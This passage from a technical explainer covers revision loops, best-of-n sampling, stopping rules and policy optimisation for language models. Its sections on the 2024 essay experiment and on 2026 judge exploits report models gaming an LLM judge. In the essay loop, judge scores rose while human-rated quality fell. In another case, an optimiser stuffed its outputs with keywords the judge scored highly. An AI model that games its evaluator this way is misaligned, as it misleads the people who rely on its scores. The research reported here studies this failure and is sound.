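6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until $D$ rounds are complete, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer in the cache.

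Li and colleagues call the explanation a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with training a network, but the method changes no weights and every step is an ordinary prompt.

One of their examples asks for the best universities for studying robotics. Four of the answers scored −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The lowest-scoring answer mentioned only MIT, while the highest listed five universities. The language model explained that the longer list was better because it was more comprehensive, and its instructions were to add information about student life, job placement rates and industry partnerships. The reward model supplied only the ranking, and the language model generated the reasons and the suggested improvements.

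The standard setting was $N = 5$ and $D = 2$, which produces 15 answers and four intermediate texts per prompt. Li and colleagues tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on demonstrations but not on preferences, and compared it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was trained on both.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations only | With the revision loop | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
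| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate (%) | 16.8 | 40.5 | 34.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 27.8 | 33.0 | 36.9 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 44.1 | 69.7 | 59.0 |
| MATH-500, accuracy (%) | 61.8 | 71.2 | 66.4 |

The two AlpacaEval rows score the same answers, but the second corrects for automated judges' preference for long ones. With that correction, the gain shrinks from 23.7 points to 5.2, so the loop probably won many comparisons by writing longer answers. The gain in mathematics is harder to dismiss because the benchmark checks the final answer. However, the table compares a single baseline answer with the best of 15 from the loop.

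In a separate test, GPT-4 judged the loop against best-of-n on a random sample of 100 prompts. The loop, which generated 15 answers, won 65.2% of comparisons with best-of-30 and 57.5% with best-of-60. These answer counts leave out the computation the loop spent on explanations and instructions, but those added only four texts, while best-of-60 generated 45 more answers than the loop.

Li and colleagues tested whether the low-scoring answer mattered by also running a version that revised the best answer alone. On the model without preference training, both versions raised the reward model's score, but the version with the low-scoring answer raised it more from the second round onward. On models that already had preference training, revising the best answer alone helped little. The first round brought the largest improvement in every case.

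More rounds of revision can make up for fewer answers per round. Two rounds of 15 answers, three rounds of 10 and four rounds of five all reached about the same score. Counting the first batch, they used 45, 40 and 25 answers in total, so the setting with the most rounds used the fewest answers.

The loop used about 9.3 petaFLOPs (quadrillions of arithmetic operations) per prompt, compared with 72,840 for one run of preference training on the same model. It uses less total compute than training until about 7,800 prompts, and more after that. It also needs a capable model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score of new answers fell from round to round, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker ability to follow the instructions.

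### Revision compared with independent sampling

Published comparisons differ on which method is better, partly because some hold the number of answers equal and others hold the number of tokens or the budget equal.

Gu and colleagues found that independent sampling did better than repeated revision when both produced the same number of answers. They tested Gemini 2.5 models, Qwen3 models and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 30 competition mathematics problems and 167 programming problems. Independent sampling ends with a selection step, but adding the same step to revision only narrowed the gap, even with a perfect selector. Long prompts also seem an unlikely cause, since Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the programming problems with no extra text in the prompt and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code.

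The remaining explanation was that the models explored too little. They spent far fewer tokens thinking when they could see an earlier solution, and they often copied it. In one case, Qwen3-14B made the same mistake in its seventh and eighth attempts, answering 147 both times when the correct answer was 735. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) calls this risk anchoring to early hypotheses.

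*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion when it compared the two methods using equal numbers of tokens. Across five open models and three reasoning benchmarks, building on earlier attempts beat voting among independent ones in 95.6% of configurations. The choice to count tokens rather than answers may explain some of the disagreement, though probably not all of it. If a revision uses fewer tokens than a fresh attempt, a fixed token budget allows more revisions than fresh attempts, which favours revision more than a comparison using equal numbers of answers would.

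A more recent comparison counts money as well. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave models one round of self-critique and revision without a reward model. They also give a simple rule for when revision pays. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $b$ the share of correct answers that it breaks. Accuracy changes by

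$$(1-a)f - ab,$$

which is positive only if $a < f/(f+b)$. Suppose revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of correct ones. The threshold is then 80%. A model that starts at 50% gains 7.5 points, while one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. Rejecting bad revisions lowers $b$, so a scorer that caught every harmful edit would make revision safe for any model.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 of 60 mathematics problems with a single answer, 48 after revision and 52 when it wrote three answers and picked one. Revision cost 9.6 cents per problem, and picking from three answers cost 17.6 cents. Qwen3-Next-80B's total fell from 31 to 30 with either method. On programming, revision changed nothing for Qwen3-Next and lost one problem for Flash, where the critique was cut off and the final submission was empty. Keeping the original program would have prevented that loss. Writing two programs and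 keeping the one that passed more of the public tests raised Qwen3-Next's score from 76 to 82 out of 100. Only these two models ran the revision protocol, once per problem, so differences of one or two problems mean little.

Revision can substantially lower a model's success rate when the model is taking actions instead of writing. When Yang and colleagues had Flash review its progress every two steps while completing tasks in simulated apps, its successes fell from 78 to 55 out of 160.

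Revision works better for translation. Wu and colleagues compared it with best-of-n sampling when translating English into six languages, giving both methods the same number of rounds. They used a learned quality metric only to pick the final version, and the revision prompt was "Please translate again for a better version". With few rounds, revision scored higher on every automatic metric. At 30 rounds the metrics gave conflicting results, and human raters found the revised translations more fluent and better in style, but less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source text loses influence as the conversation grows. When the metric was not used to pick a version, quality rose for two or three rounds and then levelled off or declined.

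They also tested why the second attempt improves. A model writes from left to right, so it translates the first sentence before it has written the second. When they translated sentences in pairs, the same sentences were translated worse when they came first than when they came second, and a second attempt largely removed the difference. Some of the benefit therefore comes from having a complete draft to read, which doesn't require the model to recognise its own mistakes.

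*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for revision on hard problems. Once sampling has solved the easy ones, each further problem can take exponentially more samples, so extra computation has to go into improving individual answers. *AgentTTS* (2025) argues instead that revision suits simpler tasks, because it needs a reasonable first answer to improve. Gu and colleagues' results favour the second view, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gained most from independent sampling on the hardest programming problems.

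These results suggest that revision works best when the first draft is mostly right and its faults are visible on reading, as with a stiff translation or an incomplete list of universities. A proof that starts from the wrong idea usually needs replacing, and a fresh sample is more likely to start from a different idea. Independent sampling also gains more when a quick and reliable check, such as a set of tests, can pick out the right answer.

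### Training a model to revise

Most models in these experiments had no special training in revision. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself while reasoning and to decide whether a correction was needed. One part of the reward compares the accuracy of an answer that contains revisions with the average accuracy of several answers written without any. It is 1 for a clear improvement, −1 for a clear decline, and −0.5 if the accuracy is about the same, to discourage needless editing. The total reward also includes a judge's score for correctness and a check of the output format.

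Across ten benchmarks, the training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 55.9 to 61.7. Prompting the untrained model to critique and revise its answers gave an average of 57.5, while instructing it to use the new format lowered the average to 40.2. The trained Qwen3-8B gained 8.2 points and used 41.6% fewer tokens.

### The 2024 essay experiment

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) give the best-known evidence that a revision loop can raise scores while quality falls. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a language model, the judge, gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy, the author, rewrote the essay. Both had the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. The loop ran for five rounds and always kept the latest version.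 They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately.

Three kinds of judge scored every version:

- The *online judge* was the one inside the loop, which could see earlier versions and its own earlier feedback.
- The *offline judge* was the same model with the same rubric, but it saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the rewriting.
- The human judges were 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay, and none saw two versions from the same run.

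With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The online judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Since both judges were the same model, the inflation came from judging inside the revision loop rather than from a general weakness at grading essays.

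Conventions was the only criterion on which the online judge and the humans agreed that the essays kept improving. On the other criteria, the human scores levelled off after one round or declined towards the end.

In one published run, for example, the judge read an essay about leading a school choral speaking team and asked the author to explore how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author added two sentences stating that it had, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returned what appears to be the same essay, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and details from 9 to 7, so part of each score was noise.

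Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores diverged clearly from the human ones when the judge and author saw the same number of rounds, more so with three than with one, but the gap wasn't statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The length of the history can't explain this, because the gap was significant when both roles saw one round but not when one of them saw three. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context make the same misjudgements, so the author writes what the judge wrongly rewards. With 23 essays per setting, though, the tests could have missed a real gap. Pairing two different models would have tested their explanation more directly, but they didn't try it.

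GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. Its scores were also inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling.

### Newer models in revision loops

Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models and human graders. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Beyond Refusal* (2026), a loop edited answers to remove sensitive personal information, and GPT-5 reached its best result by the second round. As a judge, GPT-5 agreed closely with a human audit of 400 responses and was often stricter than smaller models, even when grading its own work. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to essays, because a shallow essay is harder to recognise than a leaked personal detail.

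In 2026, revising against a judge can still raise the score without improving the output. Wahi describes a production system that repeatedly revised a prompt for finding software defects. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision of the defects found didn't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the same kind of exploit, in which the optimiser wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords the judge scored highly, and compares it to the essay results. A bad prompt has wider effects than a bad essay because the system reuses the prompt on every later input.

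Newer models also differ in how they score and when they stop. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026) had models improve a chart and score their own progress. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after 2.1 rounds on average, Gemini 3.1 Pro after 5.2 and GPT-5.2 after 8.4. Claude also scored identical charts 0.5 to 1.5 points lower than the other two, so one model could accept a score that would lead another to keep revising.

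## When to stop: target scores and sampling budgets

A program that samples or revises answers needs a stopping rule. It can stop when an answer reaches a target score, when it has used up a budget of draws or rounds, or when another attempt would probably improve the score too little to justify the extra computation. Best-of-n uses only a budget, making $n$ draws whatever the scores are. Programs with a target usually have a budget too, because otherwise they could run forever on a prompt the model can't answer.

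### A target with a cap

Suppose the draws are independent, each one reaches the target with probability $p$, and the program gives up after $N$ draws. The chance that at least one draw passes is again $1 - (1-p)^N$. The program makes draw $k+1$ only if the first $k$ draws missed, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of draws:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (1-p)^k = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}.$$

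With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 20$, the program succeeds 64% of the time and makes 12.8 draws on average. Doubling the cap to 40 raises the success rate to 87% and the average to 17.4 draws.

Best-of-20 has the same 64% chance of finding an answer that reaches the target, but it always uses 20 draws and returns the best of them instead of the first that passes. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the target that 5% of draws reach is 1.64. A program that stops at the first answer to reach this target, and returns its best answer if none of the 20 passes, gets an average score of 1.80. Best-of-20 averages 1.87. Best-of-13, which uses about as many draws as the program with the target does on average, averages 1.67. Stopping at the target gives a higher average score for about the same number of draws because it saves draws when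 a good answer comes early and uses them when it doesn't.

The developer also has to decide what happens after a failure. The program can return the best answer it has, pass the prompt to a larger model or tell the user that it found nothing good enough.

### Stopping when the next draw isn't worth its cost

The target of 1.64 was arbitrary, but the cost of a draw gives a reason to choose one target over another. Let $c$ be that cost, in the same units as the score, and let $z$ be the best score so far. A new answer with score $X$ adds $X - z$ if it is better and nothing if it is worse, because the program still has the old answer. The expected gain is $\mathbb{E}[\max(X - z, 0)]$, which shrinks as $z$ grows. The program should therefore accept the first score above the value of $z$ that solves

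$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X - z, 0)] = c.$$

Considering only one more draw is enough to decide when to stop. The best score so far never falls, so once the expected gain from another draw is below its cost, it stays below, and no series of further draws has an expected gain above its total cost. For the same reason, a cap on the number of draws doesn't change the threshold. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a more general version of this problem in the 1970s, in which each option has its own cost and distribution of rewards. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applied his solution to language models.

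For standard normal scores, the expected gain is $\varphi(z) - z(1 - \Phi(z))$, where $\varphi$ is the density of the bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of scores below $z$. This gain is 0.056 at $z = 1.2$ and 0.046 at $z = 1.3$. If each draw deducts 0.05 from the final score, the threshold is about 1.26. About 10.5% of draws score higher, so the search takes about ten draws on average.

The accepted answer scores 1.73 on average, and deducting 0.48 for the draws leaves 1.26. This equals the threshold because the accepted answer's average excess over the threshold equals the average total deduction. With the same deduction per draw, the best fixed number of draws is also ten, but best-of-10 averages 1.54 and leaves only 1.04 after the deduction. A smaller deduction per draw justifies much longer searches for modest gains. At 0.01 per draw, the threshold rises to 1.94 and the average search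 to 38 draws.

Choosing $c$ is the hard part in practice, because a developer knows how much money or time a draw takes but rarely knows how much a point of reward is worth in either.

### When the score distribution is unknown

The calculation above also assumes that the program knows how scores are distributed for the prompt. In reality it has to learn this from the same draws it is trying to save. Kalayci and colleagues designed a procedure that does both:

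1. Draw a minimum number of answers and score them.
2. Exponentiate the scores and fit an exponential curve to those above the median.
3. Use the fit to estimate the 99th percentile of the prompt's scores, $\kappa$, which serves as a benchmark.
4. Convert the best score so far, $v$, to an *acceptance rate*, $\min\big(2e^v/(e^v + e^\kappa),\ 1\big)$.
5. Compute the acceptance rate at which another draw's expected gain equals its cost, using an optimistic estimate of the upper tail.
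6. Stop if the best answer reaches that rate. Otherwise draw another answer and go back to step 2.

The optimistic estimate in step 5 guards against stopping too soon. If the first few scores happen to be close together, the program could estimate that no better score is possible and stop before further draws could correct the error. An estimate that is too high leads to only a few extra draws, which help correct it.

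The acceptance rate stands for the chance that a user would accept an answer. It is 1 for an answer at the benchmark, 0.54 for one a point below and 0.24 for one two points below. It makes the cost of a draw easier to choose, because that cost becomes a fraction of what an accepted answer is worth. At a cost of 0.001, for example, a thousand draws cost as much as one accepted answer is worth. A developer who can't estimate this fraction can set a target acceptance rate instead, such as 0.9.

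Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 answers for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. With the same average number of draws, the adaptive rule beat best-of-n in more than 54% of comparisons for most of the cost settings. With target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it needed 15% to 35% fewer draws than best-of-n for the same quality, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. These comparisons matched $n$ to each prompt separately, so the savings over a single $n$ for all prompts could be larger. However, the same reward model guided the stopping and measured the quality, and accepted answers tend to be worse than their scores suggest.

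*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread, starts with three answers, and updates its estimates after every draw. It stops early if the scores barely vary or if the best one is already far above the average. The paper compares this method with best-of-32 on competition mathematics and on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The results below use Nemotron-70B as the reward model.

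| Model | Maths accuracy, best-of-32 (%) | Maths accuracy, adaptive (%) | Average draws | AlpacaEval win rate, best-of-32 (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, adaptive (%) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4 | 32.8 | 15.8 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2 | 54.0 | 6.5 | 36.0 | 33.5 | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5 | 94.8 | 5.0 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 4.0 |

The savings are much larger than those of Kalayci and colleagues, but every result is slightly worse than best-of-32. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of adapting from that of sampling less, since a fixed best-of-8 would also use 75% fewer draws.

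Both methods lose much of the speed of parallel generation, because each sample must be scored before the program can determine whether to draw another. Drawing in small batches and applying the rule after each batch recovers part of that speed.

### Stopping a revision loop

Independent draws all come from the same distribution, but the score of a revision depends on the draft it started from. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out a stopping rule for this case. Their loop keeps the best version so far, whose score $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Another round costs $c$ and changes the score to $f(x, w)$, where $w$ is random. A final answer is worth $\beta x$, so $\beta$ is the value of a perfect score. If $V_k(x)$ is the value of having score $x$ after $k$ rounds, then

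$$V_k(x) = \max\big\{\beta x,\ -c + \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(f(x, w))]\big\}.$$

The left-hand option is to stop and the right-hand option is to run another round. The program has to stop at the final round $N$, so $V_N(x) = \beta x$, and a developer can work backwards from there.

Hammar and colleagues showed that the same stopping rule is optimal in every round if two conditions hold: a better draft leads to a better next score on average, and the expected improvement shrinks as the draft gets better. The program should then stop as soon as the score reaches a threshold $\alpha$. The threshold doesn't depend on how many rounds are left because the score can't fall, so a draft above the threshold stays above it and the unused rounds have no value. As with independent draws, the threshold is where the expected gain from one more round, $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[f(\alpha, w) - \alpha]$, equals its cost.

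The rule was tested on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks that measures how efficiently code runs. A program that failed its tests scored 0, and one that passed scored higher the less time and memory it used. Three models revised their code for ten rounds on each of 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, but every round cost about $0.01 for Haiku 4.5, $0.005 for GPT Codex Mini 5.1 and $0.0025 for Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1. If a perfect score were worth $0.10, the expected improvement needed to justify the cost of another round would be at least 0.1 for Haiku and 0.025 for Gemini.

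Hammar and colleagues fitted a curve to these results, which met both conditions, and used it to find each model's threshold. They tested the rule on 50 new tasks with four values of $\beta$. In all 12 combinations of model and $\beta$, the rule had a higher average value after costs than every fixed number of rounds from one to six and an adaptive rule that learned which of 11 thresholds worked best. Fixed numbers of rounds did poorly partly because the best number depended on $\beta$.

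The result may not carry over fully to loops that use a learned reward model. The scores came from running the code, so the models had less room to raise them without improving the answer. The model of revision also assumes that the next score depends only on the current one, not on how many rounds have failed. A language model that keeps repeating the same mistake, as Qwen3-14B did in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, breaks this assumption. A program that stops early only when it reaches a score threshold would keep requesting such revisions until it hit the cap, so it makes sense to also stop after two or three rounds without improvement.

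### Why one target doesn't fit every prompt

Setting one target for all prompts creates another problem, because scores have no common zero point across prompts. Suppose answers to the sunset question score 1 on average and answers to a tax question score −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, although people would find them equally good. With a target of 1.5, about 31% of the sunset answers pass, so the program stops after about three draws with an answer that may be little better than average. Only about one in 4,300 tax answers passes. With a cap of 20 draws, the program uses the whole budget on nearly every tax question and reports a failure, even when it has found an excellent answer.

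Setting the target at a multiple of the median score works if the scores are positive, but makes the target too easy to reach if the median is negative. In one of its experiments, *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a target of 1.25 times the median score of a calibration sample. If that median is −2, the target is −2.5, which more than half of all draws pass.

A score threshold set on one dataset can keep a much larger share of the answers in another. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) set a threshold for each of six reward models so that it kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with human ratings. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the answers in the other half. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Part of that rise may reflect a real difference between the answers, which come from different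 sources in the two datasets. But differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, and for almost none of the variation in the human ratings.

Prompts also differ in how their answers' scores are distributed around the average. *InfAlign* (2024) plotted the scores of 100 answers to each of ten prompts against the answers' ranks and found that the relationship varied from prompt to prompt. A developer who knows only a prompt's average score therefore can't tell how high an answer scoring one point above it would rank.

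*Llama 2* (2023) seems to contradict this. It found that average reward scores rose in line with human ratings on a seven-point scale, and used the score as an absolute measure of quality. But averaging over many answers removes much of the variation between prompts, and a program that decides whether to accept a single answer can't do that.

### Percentiles, labelled answers and baselines

The target can instead be a percentile of the prompt's own scores, like the 99th-percentile benchmark that Kalayci and colleagues use. This removes any constant that the reward model adds to a prompt's scores. But if the target is only a percentile, such as the 95th, each draw passes with probability 0.05 on every prompt, so the target no longer lets sampling stop sooner on easy prompts. The acceptance rate avoids this problem because it also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the best answer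 so far is 0.1 points below the benchmark, its acceptance rate is already 0.95, and the program can stop.

Percentiles also only compare answers with each other, so the best 1% of answers to a question beyond the model's ability may all be wrong. A developer needs labels to learn whether an answer is good enough. People can mark a few hundred answers as acceptable or not, and the developer can fit a curve that turns a score into the probability that the answer is acceptable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a similar approach by fitting thresholds on half of HelpSteer to limit the share of poorly rated answers. On the other half, that share stayed within five percentage points for four of the six models. This is moderately encouraging, but a new kind of prompt would probably need new labels.

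The threshold should also depend on the number of draws. Suppose none of a model's answers to a hard prompt is acceptable, but each has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold. The chance of accepting a bad answer is then 1% with one draw and 18% with 20. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) therefore sets a separate threshold for each sample size, using prompts for which the model rarely produces an acceptable answer. It identifies those prompts with its reward model, so a systematic error in the scores would also affect the thresholds.

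A developer can also correct the problem while training the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on human ratings, using one loss term for differences between answers to the same prompt and another for the prompt's average rating. They compared these with models trained on averages shuffled between prompts and models trained without averages, then kept the highest-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts. In the models with 1.7 billion parameters, training on the correct averages raised the mean rating of the kept answers by 0.11 to 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The model trained without averages ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%). Standard benchmarks test only that kind of ranking, so they would have scored the model that was worse at selecting answers across prompts higher.

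The simplest fix is to subtract the score of a baseline answer to the same prompt. The constant cancels, so a target one point above the baseline again corresponds to a 73% preference for the new answer. *Poolwise* subtracted the average score of 12 baseline answers to each prompt and again kept the top 30% across all prompts. However, the subtraction lowered the mean rating of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models, and also lowered it for two Claude models used as judges.

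This happens because the differences in score between prompts partly reflect quality. A trained network tends to give higher scores to prompts whose answers are good. On HelpSteer, a prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Subtracting a baseline removes this information along with the arbitrary differences.

This finding weakens the case for using a baseline to decide whether an answer is good enough to keep. It matters less for deciding whether to draw another, because that depends on how much better the next answer to the same prompt could be, which the constant does not affect. A percentile or a baseline is therefore suited to deciding when to stop, and a threshold calibrated on labels is suited to deciding whether to show the result.

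### Splitting a budget between easy and hard prompts

A developer with many prompts and a fixed total budget has to decide how many draws each prompt gets. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with two prompts and 50 draws. A draw succeeds with probability 0.95 on the easy prompt and 0.05 on the hard one. With 25 draws each, the expected number of prompts solved is 1.72. Giving each prompt 10 draws first, then the other 30 to whichever is still unsolved, raises the expected number to 1.87.

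Their method extends this to continuous scores. The program draws some answers to each prompt and estimates the distribution of that prompt's scores. It then assigns the remaining draws one at a time, always to the prompt whose expected best score would rise the most. This greedy procedure would be optimal if the estimates were exact, because each extra draw on a prompt adds less than the one before. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the allocation, because the procedure compares only gains. The method needs just two rounds of generation, so most of the work can still run in parallel.

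Raman and colleagues tested the method on batches of five prompts with an average budget of 120 draws per prompt, 90 of which went to the first stage. On AlpacaEval prompts, the median win rate against an equal split was between 54% and 62% across the 12 pairs of language and reward models. An equal split with a 20% larger budget did about as well as the method. The method's advantage generally grew with the number of prompts in the batch, because there were more chances to move draws to prompts where they were useful. The advantage was smallest for a pair in which most score distributions had a long lower tail, since extra draws then rarely produce a much better answer.

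*AdaBoN* uses three quarters of its sampling budget to find out which prompts need more draws. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) avoids these trial draws by training a small network to predict from the prompt alone how much each extra draw would help. In its example, "what is your name?" gets one draw and a request to balance a binary tree gets two. According to Raman and colleagues, the drawback is that the developer has to retrain the predictor whenever the language model, the sampling method or the type of prompt changes.

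The hardest prompts shouldn't always get the most draws. If each answer is either right or wrong, and a single draw is right with probability $p$, going from $k$ draws to $k+1$ raises the chance of at least one right answer by $(1-p)^k p$. With $k = 10$, that is 0.0005 for an easy prompt with $p = 0.5$, 0.035 for one with $p = 0.1$, and 0.001 for a nearly hopeless one with $p = 0.001$. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) likewise reports that another attempt helps most at intermediate difficulty. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) applies this by sorting prompts into three groups by predicted difficulty and giving more draws to the middle group than to the easy or probably unsolvable prompts.

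Splitting a computation budget across questions is closely related to deciding when to stop sampling if each draw carries a penalty. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the same penalty per unit of computation for all questions and gives each question the amount of computation that is worthwhile at that penalty. Total use falls as the penalty rises, so a binary search finds the penalty that matches the budget. A developer who doesn't know what penalty to set per draw can therefore derive it from the budget.

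## Policy optimisation: training the model to score higher

Policy optimisation changes the model's weights so that a single answer scores higher on average. For each prompt $x$, the usual goal is to maximise the expected proxy score minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

### The tilted policy

This objective has an exact solution, the *tilted policy*:

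$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The sum $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi_\tau(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

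$$J(\pi) = \tau \log Z(x) - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\tau).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\tau$, so the tilted policy is the only optimum.

The poor, fair and good answers from the best-of-n example scored 0, 1 and 3 and had reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With $\tau = 1$, their weights are 0.70, $0.25e = 0.680$ and $0.05e^3 = 1.004$, which add up to 2.384. Dividing each weight by that sum gives the row for $\tau = 1$ below.

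| Policy | Poor | Fair | Good | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Tilted, $\tau = 2$ | 0.524 | 0.308 | 0.168 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Tilted, $\tau = 1$ | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Tilted, $\tau = 0.5$ | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.888 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

At $\tau = 1$, the objective is 0.40 for the reference policy, 0.67 for best-of-4 and 0.87 for the tilted policy.

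Tilting multiplies the odds of any answer $a$ over another answer $b$ by $e^{(r_a - r_b)/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$, this factor equals the odds, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$. If 73% of labellers prefer $a$, its odds over $b$ rise by a factor of 2.7.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated score is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. Training then searches for the network whose answers come closest to that posterior. On this reading, a run can fail because the reward model defined a bad target or because training never reached a good one, and these problems need different fixes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose weights a developer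 can't change.

### Why training approaches it in steps

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1000}$ possible answers of 200 tokens, and computing the sum requires scoring every one. The model can't apply the tilt one token at a time either, because the right probability for the next token depends on the scores of all the complete answers it could lead to.

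Training therefore starts from the reference policy and moves towards the tilted one in small steps. Ordinary backpropagation can't carry the score back through the choice of tokens, since drawing a token is a discrete jump. *Policy-gradient* methods get round this with the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. If $R(y)$ is an answer's reward and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, then

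$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so a program can estimate it from samples. Each sampled answer moves the weights in the direction that makes that answer more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward.

### One training step

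1. The current policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every finished answer.
3. The program subtracts the KL penalty, $\tau \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which it adds up token by token from the two models' probabilities.
4. It estimates each answer's *advantage*, the amount by which its penalised reward exceeds what the policy usually gets on that prompt.
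5. It updates the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

The updated policy then answers the next batch. Subtracting the usual reward in step 4 leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities add up to 1, but it removes a lot of noise. Without the subtraction, if every answer to a prompt scored about 100, the program would raise the probability of whatever the policy happened to write.

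Suppose training has moved the probabilities of the poor, fair and good answers to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, with $\tau$ still at 1. The good answer is now six times as likely as under the reference policy, so its penalty is $\log 6$, or 1.79, and its reward drops from 3 to 1.21. The fair answer's penalised reward is 0.82. The poor answer has become less likely, so its penalty is negative and its reward rises from 0 to 0.56. The average is 0.83, which makes the advantages −0.27 for the poor answer, −0.01 for the fair one and 0.38 for the good one, so the update still favours the good answer. When the policy reaches the tilted policy, all three answers have the same penalised reward, 0.87, so every advantage is zero and so is the average update.

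### PPO: clipped updates and a value network

Writing answers is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch, usually one to four according to the RLHF Book. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, corrects for this with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it. It maximises

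$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the token's advantage and clipping holds the ratio between two limits.

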